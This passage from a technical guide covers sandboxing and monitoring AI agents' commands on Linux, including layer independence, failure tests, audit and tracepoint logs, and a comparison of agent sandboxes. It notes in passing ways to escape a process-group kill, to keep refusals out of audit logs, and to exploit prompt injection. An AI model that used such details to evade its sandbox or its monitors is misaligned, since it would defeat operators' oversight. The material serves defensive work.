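The kernel first looks up the path. `/srv/runs/18` belongs to root and to run 18's group, so UID 30017 has no search permission and the call fails with EACCES. If an operator had loosened that directory's permissions by mistake, the lookup would succeed, but the kernel would then check who owns the project. The owner is UID 30018, so the call would fail with EPERM.

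File ownership protects run 18 from run 17 only if run 17 has no leftover capabilities. CAP_FOWNER lets a process change the mode of files it doesn't own, and Landlock's file rules wouldn't stop it. A Landlock ruleset that denies capabilities under ABI 12 would.

**Leaving the process group.** Suppose pytest has process ID 5000 and leads process group 5000. One of its tests starts a database with process ID 5012, and the database calls `setsid`. At 605 seconds, the supervisor sends SIGKILL to the group:

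| Process | Process group | cgroup | After the group kill | After the cgroup kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000, pytest | 5000 | `run17` | Dead | Dead |
| 5012, database | 5012 | `run17` | Running | Dead |

A command can escape the process-group kill by starting a new session, which takes no privileges, but to leave its cgroup it must write to files that belong to root. The cgroup kill therefore depends on running the command as a non-root user. A command still running as root could move itself to another cgroup, unless Landlock kept it from opening files under `/sys/fs/cgroup`.

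**Connecting to another address.** Landlock's port rules let the run connect to port 3128 for the proxy, but they can't limit those connections to the proxy's address. The firewall rules for run UIDs can set that limit. In these examples, 203.0.113.9 represents a machine on the internet.

| Connection from the run | Landlock | Firewall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP to 127.0.0.1, port 3128 | Allows | Allows | Reaches the proxy |
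| TCP to 203.0.113.9, port 3128 | Allows | Rejects | Fails |
| TCP to 127.0.0.1, port 5432 | Refuses | Rejects | Fails |
| Multipath TCP to 203.0.113.9, port 443 | No effect | Rejects | Fails |

Landlock is a useful second layer, but it can't replace the firewall. If somebody unloads the firewall table by mistake, Landlock still blocks ordinary TCP connections to most services. However, the agent could then reach any internet server listening on port 3128, the proxy's port, and could use Multipath TCP to connect to any port.

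### Whether the layers are independent

Multiplying the chances that each layer fails gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. Scarab-Runtime's *Sandboxing Overview*, the documentation for a system that runs AI agents, describes its sandbox as five independent, kernel-enforced mechanisms and says that bypassing one doesn't compromise the others.

The details of Scarab-Runtime's design don't support this. One of the five layers checks tool calls in an ordinary program, so the kernel doesn't enforce it. A single module generates all the kernel profiles from the agent's manifest, and a single daemon, which isn't subject to those profiles, applies them. The threat list also assigns exactly one layer to each threat, so according to that list, nothing else enforces the restriction if that layer fails. This is good coverage, but layers that each handle a different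 threat don't back each other up.

Some of those threats do have a second possible layer of defense. *Admin Hardening Options* points out that Ubuntu 24.04 uses AppArmor to restrict new user namespaces, although Scarab-Runtime lists only seccomp as blocking them and states that AppArmor can't.

Run 17 has little redundancy either. Of the nine hazards in the table, only one has two layers that each stop it. Five have one such layer, and three have none.

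Even two layers that cover the same hazard can fail together. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing for reasons of its own. If the two were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of cases. Now add a shared cause that disables both in 0.1% of cases. With *q* for the separate chance and *c* for the shared one, the chance that both fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*² = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 0.11%, eleven times the first estimate. A third layer with the same shared cause lowers the figure only to about 0.1%, whereas multiplying three separate chances would give one in a million. The numbers are invented, and real failures aren't random draws, because an attacker who finds a working flaw can use it every time. Still, the calculation shows why reducing the shared causes soon becomes more useful than adding layers.

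For the example host, the main shared causes are these:

| Shared cause | What fails together | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel flaw that gives a run control of kernel memory | Every layer on the host | Keeping credentials off the host, and a firewall on another machine |
| A failed change of user that leaves the command running as root | File permissions, the UID firewall, the disk quota and the protection of cgroup files | Landlock and seccomp |
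| A supervisor that gives number 17 to two runs | Everything that separates those two runs | The layers that protect the rest of the host |
| An attacker in control of the supervisor | Every layer, for all later runs | Removing the supervisor's root access |

The supervisor derives each run's UID, workspace, Landlock rules, cgroup and network namespace from its run number, so two runs numbered 17 would share all of them. This mistake is easy to overlook because every check would appear to work. Landlock, for example, would correctly allow both runs into `/srv/runs/17`. The firewall is less exposed to such mistakes because the operating system loads its rules at boot and they cover the whole range of run UIDs.

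A launcher that ignores errors can also silently omit a layer. A systemd commit message describes tests in which services occasionally ran without their system-call filter. The code that loaded the filter treated only two kinds of error as fatal and continued after any others.

Other failures stay within one layer. The Landlock flaw involving moved directories could give a process more access under Landlock, but file permissions still applied. A mistaken `chmod` on a home directory doesn't change Landlock's rules. Layers work best against operators' mistakes and flaws in a single check. They help far less once a run can overwrite kernel memory, because the kernel stores UIDs, Landlock domains and cgroup membership there. seccomp is unusual because it makes such an overwrite less likely, by keeping the run away from some of the kernel code where the flaws that allow it occur.

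### What the supervisor's privileges cost

The supervisor needs CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID to change users, CAP_KILL to end a run, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN to join namespaces and set quotas. Giving it only these capabilities instead of full root access adds little security, because a process with CAP_SETUID can become root.

This is a lot of power for a program that reads a run's output, handles its files and may also talk to the model's provider. A flaw in its JSON parser could give an attacker control of the whole host, even if every restriction on run 17 worked. Vulners' *OESA-2026-2279 systemd security update* (2026) lists a similar risk in systemd's container launcher, versions 233 to 259, where a crafted configuration file could let a container act on the host.

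A better design moves the privileged steps into a small helper and runs the rest of the runtime as an ordinary user. The helper accepts only three requests:

```
start RUN COMMAND    launch a command in this run
stop RUN             end every process in this run
clean RUN            check for leftovers and release the UID
```

The helper checks the run number and looks up the UID, the workspace and the limits in a configuration file that only root can change. It passes the command to exec without interpreting it, and the output goes straight to the supervisor through pipes. The helper can fork more safely than the full runtime because it has a single thread and no API keys in memory.

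The helper should be a service that listens on a UNIX socket rather than a setuid program. A setuid program would inherit its caller's environment, open files and working directory, and a mistake in handling any of them could give the caller root's privileges. For example, the Linux kernel documentation notes that the dynamic loader treats environment variables that begin with `LD_` differently for setuid programs. A service that systemd starts at boot inherits nothing from the runtime. It can get the UID at the other end of each connection from the kernel and refuse everyone except the runtime, which also keeps runs from using the helper.

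The helper reduces the damage a compromised supervisor can do. An attacker could still use the runtime's API keys and start commands in every run, which is enough to read each run's project. But the attacker couldn't use the allowed requests to become root or change the limits.

systemd could serve as the helper, since it already runs as root and operators have to trust it anyway. Version 261 added a new method for starting transient units, `StartTransient()`, according to systemd. But a runtime that may start any transient unit can choose `User=root`, so this permission is as powerful as root access. The operator should instead install a template unit with fixed settings and allow the runtime to start and stop only instances of that template. polkit, the service that authorises such requests, can enforce this by unit name.

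The helper is worth the extra work on a host that runs other people's jobs. A supervisor running as root is acceptable for a first version, as long as the model loop is already a separate process without root.

### When the runtime can't change users

On a laptop or a shared cluster, the runtime often has no root access and nobody to install a helper, so its commands run under the developer's own UID. Without privileges, the launcher can still clear the environment, close descriptors, start a session, set no_new_privs, enforce Landlock and load a seccomp filter.

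The remaining layers depend heavily on Landlock, which has to keep commands away from the developer's SSH keys and protect the runtime by restricting tracing and signals. Landlock can't prevent `chmod`, so a command can change the mode of any reachable file the developer owns. That could lock the developer out of a project or expose private files to other users of the machine.

cgroup limits are still possible if systemd runs a manager for the developer's account, because that manager can create cgroups without root. The developer's UID then owns the cgroup files, so only Landlock stops a command from moving itself to a group without limits. Commands might also ask the manager to start a program outside the sandbox. *Admin Hardening Options* therefore tells administrators to disable these managers wherever Landlock is the only sandbox. The same guide proposes firewall rules that match a cgroup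 created by the user's manager, which can't work once the manager is gone. Its warning dates from kernels that couldn't restrict connections to UNIX sockets. From Linux 7.1, Landlock can block the manager's socket, so an operator can keep both the manager and the sandbox.

A firewall that matches UIDs can't distinguish the agent from the developer if both run under the same UID. The alternative is to run the agent in an empty network namespace, where it can reach a proxy through a UNIX socket. An ordinary user can create the namespace by first creating a user namespace, but Ubuntu 24.04 blocks this for bubblewrap until an administrator installs an AppArmor profile.

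Because so much depends on Landlock, a launcher should never continue without it. *sandbox_linux.rs*, source code for sandboxing terminal commands, correctly sets no_new_privs before enforcing Landlock, both between fork and exec. But if the kernel lacks Landlock and the user has allowed network access, it logs a warning and runs the command unsandboxed. If the kernel lacks Landlock and the user has forbidden network access, it refuses to start. If the user has forbidden network access but the kernel supports only Landlock's file rules and not its network rules, it only warns that the network restriction may be missing.

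The same code lets commands read the whole `~/.config` directory. Many programs store settings there that a shell needs, but some also store access tokens. File permissions would usually protect those tokens from such a broad rule if the commands ran under a separate UID. Because they don't, the launcher should allow only the files that the command needs.

This setup is reasonable for a developer who runs one agent on their own project and keeps few credentials on the machine. It doesn't suit a host that runs jobs for several people under one account. There, one Landlock rule with too broad a path would expose one person's work to another's agent, because file permissions don't separate jobs that share an account.

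## Testing the sandbox and reading its logs

If the launcher skipped Landlock by mistake, run 17's test suite would still pass, because it only reads its own project, writes its own reports and exits. The kernel permits all of that with or without a sandbox. A test of a restriction therefore has to attempt the forbidden action and check that the attempt fails.

### Tests that must fail

The supervisor can start these tests as an ordinary run, with a small probe program in place of pytest. The example host reserves run number 999 for them, with UID 30999 and the same limits as run 17. The probe must go through the normal launcher, because a test script with its own setup code would test only that code.

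Each forbidden action needs an exact expected result. Suppose the probe tries to open a file outside the Landlock rules, and the test accepts any failure. If somebody has deleted the file, the open fails with ENOENT ("No such file or directory"), and the test passes even on a host without Landlock. This function accepts only the right error:

```python
def must_fail(expected, action, *args):
    try:
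        action(*args)
    except OSError as error:
        return error.errno == expected
    return False

must_fail(errno.EACCES, open, "/srv/canary/open.txt")
```

The test also needs a file that the sandboxed user could otherwise read. If only root could read it, file permissions would refuse the open with the same error, and the test would again pass without Landlock. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock Trace Events*, demonstrates a refusal with `/etc/passwd` because every user may read that file, so only Landlock can be the cause. Wherever possible, a test should attempt something that only one layer blocks.

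| Action | Required result | Layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/srv/canary/open.txt`, which is open to everyone | EACCES | Landlock |
| Read a root-only file inside the workspace | EACCES | File permissions |
| Create a user namespace | EPERM | seccomp |
| Connect to a test server on the host's 127.0.0.1 | ECONNREFUSED | Network namespace |
| Keep forking | EAGAIN with 256 processes in the cgroup | `pids.max` |
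| Write to 5 GiB of memory | Death by SIGKILL, and a higher `oom_kill` count | `memory.max` |
| Keep four threads busy for ten seconds | About 20 seconds of CPU time | `cpu.max` |
| Write past the disk quota | EDQUOT | Disk quota |
| Start a process that calls `setsid`, ignores SIGTERM and outlasts a short timeout | An empty cgroup, and no process with UID 30999 | Timeout and cgroup kill |

Several of these tests can pass for the wrong reason. A connection to an unused port fails on any machine, so the supervisor has to start the test server on the host first. A fork can also fail with EAGAIN because of `RLIMIT_NPROC`, so the test should check that the cgroup's count of refused forks went up. The memory test must write to the memory it requests, since the kernel charges most memory to the cgroup only at the first write.

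The supervisor should determine each probe's result from outside the sandbox, because a probe that the kernel has killed can't report anything. Even when a probe survives, the cgroup's counters are more reliable than its output.

The operator should also check that each test can fail. On a spare host, they can remove one layer at a time from the launcher and run all the tests. If the tests still pass without Landlock, the canary file is badly placed.

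### Tests that must succeed

A ruleset that allowed only `/usr` would pass the canary test, but no agent could work under it. The probe therefore also has to do what a real run does:

- import a package from the shared directory, write a report in the workspace and have the supervisor collect it
- start a server on its own loopback interface and connect to it
- hold 200 processes open, and separately write to 3 GiB of memory
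- run a sample project with one passing and one failing test, and return pytest's exit status of 1 along with the name of the failing test

The third item, together with the failures at 256 processes and 5 GiB, shows that the limits are roughly where the operator intended. The last item detects a runtime that loses output or reports every finished command as a success.

### When to repeat them

The supervisor should run the tests each time it starts, before it accepts work. The memory test briefly needs as much memory as a full run, which is easiest to spare while the host is idle. Testing at startup also covers kernel updates, since a new kernel normally requires a reboot. Changes to the launcher or the firewall rules require running the tests again separately.

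Passing the sandbox tests on one host is weak evidence that they will pass on a different type of host. *Admin Hardening Options* describes a sandbox that falls back from bubblewrap to Landlock on a default Ubuntu 24.04 host. The fallback has no private `/tmp`, so the same installation gives different protection on different distributions. The guide tells administrators to run two scripts after installation, one to test the isolation and one to test whether users can weaken the administrator's settings.

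### How a silent fallback appears

These signs show that a layer is missing:

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Landlock is off at boot | The version query fails, and the kernel log lacks "landlock: Up and running" |
| The launcher ignored a Landlock error | The probe can read the canary file, although the kernel log looks right |
| The memory controller is off | The run's cgroup has no `memory.max` file |
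| Nobody set the memory limit | `memory.max` contains the word `max` |
| The launcher didn't enter the cgroup | `/proc/5000/cgroup` doesn't show `/agents/run17` |
| no_new_privs or the seccomp filter is missing | `/proc/5000/status` shows `NoNewPrivs: 0` or `Seccomp: 0` |

A shell script can easily cause the cgroup faults. According to Heo, the kernel creates a controller's files in a cgroup only once the parent cgroup has turned that controller on. If the memory controller is off, writing `4G` to `memory.max` prints an error, but a script without `set -e` carries on.

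The supervisor can run the last four checks at every launch, since they only involve reading a few small files. `/proc` doesn't show whether a process is in a Landlock domain, so checking that layer requires the canary test or the kernel's trace events.

### Landlock's audit records

Audit is the Linux system for recording security events. Since ABI 7, in Linux 6.15, Landlock can send it a record of each refused request. With the settings used so far, however, run 17 would produce none. By default the kernel logs refusals only while a process is still running the program that created the domain, on the theory that a program should know its own behaviour but not necessarily that of other programs. The launcher creates run 17's domain and then executes pytest, so everything pytest does falls outside the default. The launcher has to ask for those records:

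```c
if (landlock_restrict_self(ruleset,
        LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON) != 0) _exit(126);
```

This call fails with EINVAL on kernels with a Landlock ABI below 7. The flag controls only logging, not restrictions, so the launcher can reasonably omit it on those kernels instead of refusing the run.

Suppose one of run 17's tests opens a data file that the operator forgot to allow. Audit then writes records like these, shortened here:

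```
type=LANDLOCK_ACCESS msg=audit(1791374400.412:8841): domain=1c07a52e4
    blockers=fs.read_file path="/srv/shared/fixtures/users.json" ...
type=LANDLOCK_DOMAIN msg=audit(1791374400.412:8841): domain=1c07a52e4
    status=allocated mode=enforcing pid=5000 uid=30017 ...
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791374400.412:8841): syscall=257
    success=no exit=-13 ... pid=5003 uid=30017 comm="python3" ...
```

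All three records have the serial number 8841 because they describe one event. `blockers` gives the missing permission, here reading a file. `exit=-13` is EACCES, the error the test received. The middle record appears only with a domain's first logged refusal, and it links the domain to run 17 through the UID. After the domain's last process exits, another record gives the total number of refusals. According to Salaün, the kernel never reuses a domain ID until the machine restarts, so the ID is a better key for old logs than a UID that returns to the pool.

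A run leaves no Landlock records if it never breaks a rule or if it runs without Landlock, so an empty log isn't evidence that the sandbox was on.

Salaün recommends the logging flag only where every program is expected to keep to the rules, because the log otherwise fills up. An agent's commands can't be expected to do that, but without the flag the log leaves them out. It's better to turn logging on and suppress records of known, harmless denials. Suppose a code formatter looks for `/etc/formatter.conf` at startup but works fine without it. Since ABI 10, the launcher can add a rule for that file with no permissions and the flag `LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_QUIET`, and list reading in the ruleset's `quiet_access_fs` field. The formatter still can't read the file, but audit no longer records the attempts. Audit would still record an attempt to write to it, because `quiet_access_fs` doesn't list writing.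 A quiet rule for a directory also covers everything below it, so one for `/etc` would hide attempts worth knowing about.

Some refusals never reach these records. Audit can drop records when its queue is full. By design, the kernel does not log certain checks that only test a permission, such as those made when a process reads another's `/proc/<pid>/status`. A hostile program can also keep its attempts out of the audit log by adding its own Landlock layer that refuses the same files without logging, though this gives it no extra access.

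Landlock also doesn't log refusals by other layers. For file permissions, the operator can add an audit rule:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S open,openat,openat2 -F exit=-EACCES
   -F uid>=30000 -F uid<=30999 -k run_denied
```

The rule that records failed file opens belongs on one line in the rules file. *Admin Hardening Options* suggests a broader rule that records every file an agent's account opens. A single test suite can open thousands of files, so recording only the failures is more practical for daily use.

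### Tracepoints in Linux 7.3

A tracepoint is a place in the kernel's code where an administrator can switch on event reporting. Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) adds tracepoints for Landlock to Linux 7.3. They are off by default, but once switched on, they report refusals regardless of the audit settings and quiet rules. Each event has a `logged` field that shows whether the domain's settings would also send it to audit.

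Tracepoints can also show that a restriction took effect, which audit can't do for a run that breaks no rules:

```
python3-5000 ... landlock_enforce_domain: domain=1c07a52e4
    complete=1 process_wide=1 no_new_privs=1
```

Together, `complete=1` and `process_wide=1` mean that the domain now applies to the whole process. With this event enabled, the supervisor can require one such line per Landlock layer in every launch. The launcher enforced the rules before exec, but the process name appears as `python3` because tracing shows the latest name for a process ID.

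Audit is better for permanent records because its format is stable and most log software can read it, while the text format of trace events may change between kernels. The `landlock_check_rule_*` events show which rule granted which permission. They help explain a puzzling refusal, but they fire so often that an operator should turn them on only briefly.

Audit logs and traces cover the whole machine and contain other runs' file paths, so only the supervisor or a trusted collector should read them and extract the entries for one run.

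### The cgroup counters

| File and field | What it counts |
|---|---|
| `memory.events`: `oom` | Times the run hit its own memory limit and an allocation was about to fail |
| `memory.events`: `oom_kill` | The run's processes that an OOM killer ended |
| `pids.events`: `max` | Forks refused at the process limit |
| `cpu.stat`: `nr_throttled` | Periods in which the run used up its CPU quota |

If `oom_kill` rises but `oom` doesn't, the run stayed within its 4 GiB and died because the host, or the `agents` group, ran out of memory. That is for the operator to fix, and advice to use less memory would mislead the model. Some failed allocations return an error to the program instead of causing a kill, so a test can also report that it's out of memory while `oom_kill` stays at 0.

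The counters accumulate from the cgroup's creation, so the supervisor should read them before and after each tool call and store the differences. On newer kernels, it can get the peak memory use for each call by writing to `memory.peak` at the start and reading from the same open file descriptor at the end. These files disappear when the supervisor removes the cgroup's directory, so it must take the last readings before then.

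### A record for run 17

This is the record for the test suite that couldn't read its data file:

```json
{
  "run": 17, "uid": 30017, "command": "python3 -m pytest",
  "exit_status": 1, "signal": null, "killed_by_supervisor": false,
  "elapsed_s": 481, "cpu_s": 958, "memory_peak_mib": 2210,
  "oom": 0, "oom_kill": 0, "forks_refused": 0,
  "periods_throttled": 37, "output_cut": false,
  "landlock_domain": "1c07a52e4",
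  "denied": [{"action": "fs.read_file",
              "path": "/srv/shared/fixtures/users.json"}]
}
```

The same fields distinguish it from other endings:

| | Failing tests | Timeout | Memory kill | Denied file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit status or signal | Status 1 | Signal 15 or 9 | Signal 9 | Status 1 |
| Killed by the supervisor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Elapsed time | 481 s | 600–605 s | 95 s | 481 s |
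| `oom_kill` | 0 | 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| Refused files | None | None | None | `users.json` |

Failing tests and a denied file produce the same exit status, so you can tell them apart only by checking the list of refusals. A refusal on the list may still be harmless, like the formatter's, but it probably caused the failure if the test's error message mentions the same path.

If a test with a short internal deadline fails and the run spent most of its periods throttled, the code may be fine.

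### What to tell the model

A model that receives only "Permission denied" may try `chmod`, then `sudo`, then a copy of the file. The supervisor should state the cause, say whether the same command could succeed on a second try, and suggest something the model can change:

| Ending | Message to the model |
|---|---|
| Failing tests | pytest's output, with nothing added |
| Timeout | "Stopped at the 600-second limit. The same command will probably time out again. Run fewer tests at a time." |
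| Memory kill | "Killed at the 4 GiB memory limit. Use fewer test workers." |
| Denied file | "The sandbox doesn't allow reading users.json. Changing its permissions won't help. If the task needs this file, say so in your answer." |
| Host out of memory | "The host ran out of memory. Your code may not be at fault. You can retry once." |

Run 17's timeout also ends the run, so that message belongs in its final report.

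The sandbox in *Admin Hardening Options* replaces mail programs with a stub that exits immediately with a message explaining the policy. Without the stub, a blocked connection would hang for 30 seconds and look like a temporary fault, so the agent would probably try again.

These messages should reach the model in a separate field from the command's output. Otherwise, if a test printed "Killed at the 4 GiB memory limit", the model would have no way to distinguish that line from a sandbox message.

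A person should see some refusals as well. Salaün considers a large number of them a sign of either an attack or a mistake in the rules. One refused data file is probably a mistake in the rules, but a person should review attempts to read several users' SSH directories before the run continues.

### What the tests can't show

Passing tests show that the kernel blocked the listed actions on that host at that time, but other routes out of the sandbox may exist. For example, the tests above don't cover world-accessible UNIX sockets, so before Linux 7.1 a launcher could pass every test and still leave those sockets reachable by the run.

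The operator should therefore add a test whenever a kernel changelog, an incident or a colleague's review reveals a new route. The next test to add is a connection to a world-accessible UNIX socket under `/run`. On Linux 7.1 or later, this connection must fail with EACCES if the launcher handles that action.

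## Existing agent sandboxes, and when to use a virtual machine

Several published sandboxes already combine these layers, so few operators need to write the whole launcher themselves. The sandboxes differ in which layers they use and in what happens when one is missing. Their defaults change often, and the ones given here come from the makers' documentation from May to August 2026.

### Sandlock's split between kernel and supervisor

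Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) runs a command under the developer's own account, without root, cgroups or a container image. The developer chooses the readable and writable directories, the TCP ports and the forbidden system calls before the command starts, so Sandlock passes those rules to Landlock and seccomp. While the command runs, Sandlock's supervisor makes the decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which host it contacts.

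An ordinary seccomp filter can't decide them, because it can't read the memory that holds an address or a path. Sandlock uses a related feature called seccomp user notification, which pauses a system call and lets another process decide what happens to it. When a test calls `connect`, the steps are these:

1. The kernel pauses the test's thread and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the test's memory and checks the copy against a list of allowed hosts.
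3. If the host is on the list, the supervisor duplicates the test's socket, connects it using its own copy of the address, and returns the result to the test.

The kernel never rereads the original address, so another thread can't bypass the check by changing what's stored there afterwards. This doesn't work for `execve`, because the call replaces the process that makes it, so the supervisor can't make it for the test. Instead, the supervisor freezes every thread and process that shares the caller's memory before it reads the arguments. If it can't freeze them, for instance because Yama blocks tracing, the call fails with EPERM.

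An application can use these events to tighten the rules partway through a command. For example, an installation script could have network access only until it starts the test runner. Wang and Zheng warn that the arguments are only a hint, because a hostile program can rename or reimplement any tool a rule looks for.

The resource limits are weaker than cgroup limits. The supervisor adds up the address space a command requests, so a program that reserves far more than it uses could hit the limit early. It limits CPU time by repeatedly pausing and resuming the command's process group, but a process can leave that group. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for buggy code and recommend cgroups for hostile code.

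They ran ten checks, including reading outside the allowed directories, contacting an unlisted host and exceeding the process limit. All ten gave the expected result. These results show that the rules take effect, as the probe does for run 17, but the checks were not an attempt to break out of the sandbox.

On a six-core machine, `/bin/echo` took about 5 ms longer in Sandlock than without a sandbox. Running it in Docker took roughly 44 times as long as in Sandlock. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within measurement noise. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate.

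The Redis test used only Sandlock's default static rules, so it mostly shows that Landlock and seccomp barely slow a program once it is running. The supervisor slows programs more. When it handled every network message, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. A test suite with 100,000 such exchanges would take 3.5 seconds longer, which few people would notice. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until somebody accepts them, and by default this sends file operations through the supervisor too. Wang and Zheng give no timings for a build in that mode, where the delay could matter much more.

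### OpenShell, Codex and separate users

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for whole agents, starts up in a similar sequence to run 17. It enters a network namespace, switches to a user called `sandbox`, enforces Landlock and then loads a seccomp filter. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives another reason to change user before enforcing Landlock. Changing user requires reading `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, which the Landlock rules may not allow.

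All traffic from the sandbox goes to a proxy, which refuses any connection that the policy doesn't list. Each entry names a host, a port and the programs that may connect. The proxy records a hash of each program at its first connection and refuses the program if the hash later changes.

OpenShell also keeps the model provider's API key out of the sandbox. The agent sends its requests to a local address, `inference.local`, and a gateway outside the sandbox adds the key. The model loop can therefore run inside the sandbox without access to the key.

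Two of its defaults need changing before unattended use. The Landlock setting defaults to `best_effort`, so on a kernel without Landlock the sandbox still starts and logs a high-severity finding, which helps only if somebody reads it. With `hard_requirement`, the sandbox does not start on such a kernel. Rules about individual web requests default to `audit`, which logs a forbidden request and then forwards it. NVIDIA recommends starting with `audit` to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to `enforce`.

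Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network when Willison described its Linux sandbox in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it switched from Landlock to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and still uses seccomp.

Bubblewrap can mount a subdirectory read-only inside a writable workspace, which Landlock handles badly because a rule that allows writing to a directory also allows writing to everything below it. By default, commands in Codex can write to the workspace but not to its `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` directories, which keeps them from planting a git hook for the developer to run later. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback for hosts where bubblewrap doesn't work, and refuses policies that the fallback can't enforce, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. An OpenAI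 commit message describes switching everyone to the older Landlock code as weakening the default sandbox.

According to OpenAI, Codex uses the first `bwrap` program it finds on the `PATH`, so the `PATH` should not include any directory that an agent can write to. The built-in workspace profile mainly limits writing and network access. OpenAI's example profile also hides the rest of the disk by adding a rule that denies reads from the root directory. A developer who keeps SSH keys on the machine should add such a rule.

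In *Run isolated AI agents in one sandbox*, the cloud hosting company Vercel gives each agent its own Linux account and home directory inside one small virtual machine. Agents that need to share files get a common group. Removing an agent from the group affects only new commands, because a running process keeps the groups it already has. The application can run any command as root by setting `sudo: true`, so it shouldn't let the model set that option.

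*asb*, a small, early-stage project, applies the same idea to an ordinary Linux machine. Each sandbox is an account with an empty home directory, and the developer grants it access to projects through ACLs. *asb* doesn't restrict network access or hide world-readable files, and its documentation recommends using a virtual machine for hostile code.

In the table, "not covered" means that the maker's paper or guide describes no such control. The Codex column describes permission profiles on Linux.

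| | Sandlock | OpenShell | Codex | Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The developer's | `sandbox` | The developer's | One for each agent |
| File rules | Landlock, with optional held-back changes | Landlock | Bubblewrap mounts | File permissions |
| Network | List of allowed hosts and ports | Namespace and proxy, with every host refused by default | Off by default | No separate rules for each user |
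| Resource ceilings | Memory, CPU, processes and descriptors, without cgroups | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered for each user |
| Termination | Kills a process that exceeds its memory limit | Not covered | Not covered | The application signals a command |
| If a layer is missing | Refuses to start below Landlock ABI 6 | Continues with a logged finding, unless set to stop | Refuses policies it can't enforce | Not covered |

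These systems concentrate on files and the network. An operator who adopts one usually still has to add ceilings, a timeout and a kill that reaches every process. OpenShell's guide even lists fork bombs among the things its process layer protects against, but describes no limit on the number of processes. Where OpenShell runs in Docker or Kubernetes, the operator can set one there. For Codex on a laptop, systemd can provide the ceilings:

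```sh
systemd-run --user --scope \
  -p MemoryMax=4G -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p TasksMax=256 codex
```

Codex and its commands then share one cgroup, so a test that runs out of memory may get Codex killed too. That is inconvenient, but better than losing the whole desktop session.

### What bubblewrap and containers add

Bubblewrap starts a program in a new mount namespace, whose directory tree is empty until the caller adds something. This command gives run 17's tests a private view of files and processes:

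```sh
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --bind /srv/runs/17 /srv/runs/17 \
  --ro-bind /srv/runs/17/project/.git /srv/runs/17/project/.git \
  --tmpfs /tmp --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-net --new-session \
  --chdir /srv/runs/17/project \
  /usr/bin/python3 -m pytest
```

Inside the sandbox, `/home` and `/srv/runs/18` don't exist, so the run can't even use `stat` on files there, as it sometimes could with Landlock alone. The tests also get their own `/tmp` and see only their own processes. The fourth line of the command makes the git directory read-only, so the agent can't commit its changes and the supervisor has to commit them after the run.

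Landlock and run 17's seccomp filter would both block bubblewrap's setup, so the launcher should switch to UID 30017, start bubblewrap, and apply them inside the sandbox. Bubblewrap can load the seccomp filter itself just before it starts the command.

A container adds an image, which is a complete set of system files that the operator can prepare in advance. That solves a practical problem for an agent that needs a particular compiler or an old version of Python. Otherwise a container engine mostly configures kernel features that run 17 already uses. In Docker, the closest equivalent is:

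```sh
docker run --rm --user 30017:30017 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges --network none \
  --cpus 2 --memory 4g --memory-swap 4g --pids-limit 256 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --volume /srv/runs/17:/srv/runs/17 \
  --workdir /srv/runs/17/project \
  test-image python3 -m pytest
```

`test-image` is a placeholder for an image with Python and the project's dependencies. Without `--user`, the tests run as whichever user the image specifies, often root. Docker doesn't enforce a ten-minute limit, so the supervisor still needs its own timer. Only the small privileged helper should have access to Docker's socket.

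Bubblewrap and containers hide things by leaving them out of a run's view, but like the other layers they depend on the host's kernel.

### One sandbox for the run, or one for each call

A sandbox can cover a whole run, as OpenShell's does, or a single command, as Sandlock's does. Wang and Zheng argue for sandboxing each command because an agent's needs change from step to step. `npm install` has to download packages and write to the project's dependency directory. The tests that follow need neither permission, but a sandbox that covers both steps has to allow everything either step needs.

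They're also concerned about prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. The damage is worst when one context combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Sandlock can connect commands through pipes and give each its own rules. In one example, the first command can read a private file, and the second converts the text to capitals but can't open the file. A developer could likewise block the step that reads web pages from opening private files.

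This separation depends on how the developer divides the work. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock can't check whether the division makes sense, and that a compromised step still controls what it writes into the pipe. A shared workspace can also let data pass between calls that were meant to be isolated. Suppose one call can read a private dataset but has no network access, and the next has network access but can't open the dataset. If both can use `/srv/runs/17`, the first can copy the data there and the second can upload it. Such calls need their own workspaces, or a supervisor that controls which files pass between them.

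One reason to put each run in a single sandbox is that many runtimes' file tools run inside the agent program itself, so a sandbox around shell commands doesn't affect them. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, therefore proposes separate permission rules for the file tools in Anthropic's Claude Code, alongside the sandbox for its Bash commands. NJannasch's *Sandboxing AI Agents* reports the same gap in a setup that combines separate users with Landlock. Codex's profiles likewise don't cover MCP servers, programs that give a model additional tools. If the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, the same kernel rules apply to all the tools that run there.

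A sandbox that lasts for the whole run also keeps background programs usable, because all calls can share one Landlock domain.

Start-up time used to be a stronger argument for the larger unit. Wang and Zheng give approximate times for several tools, and the last column multiplies them by 1,000 calls:

| Tool | Start-up time | Over 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 6 seconds |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | 30 seconds |
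| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Docker without root | 300 ms | 5 minutes |

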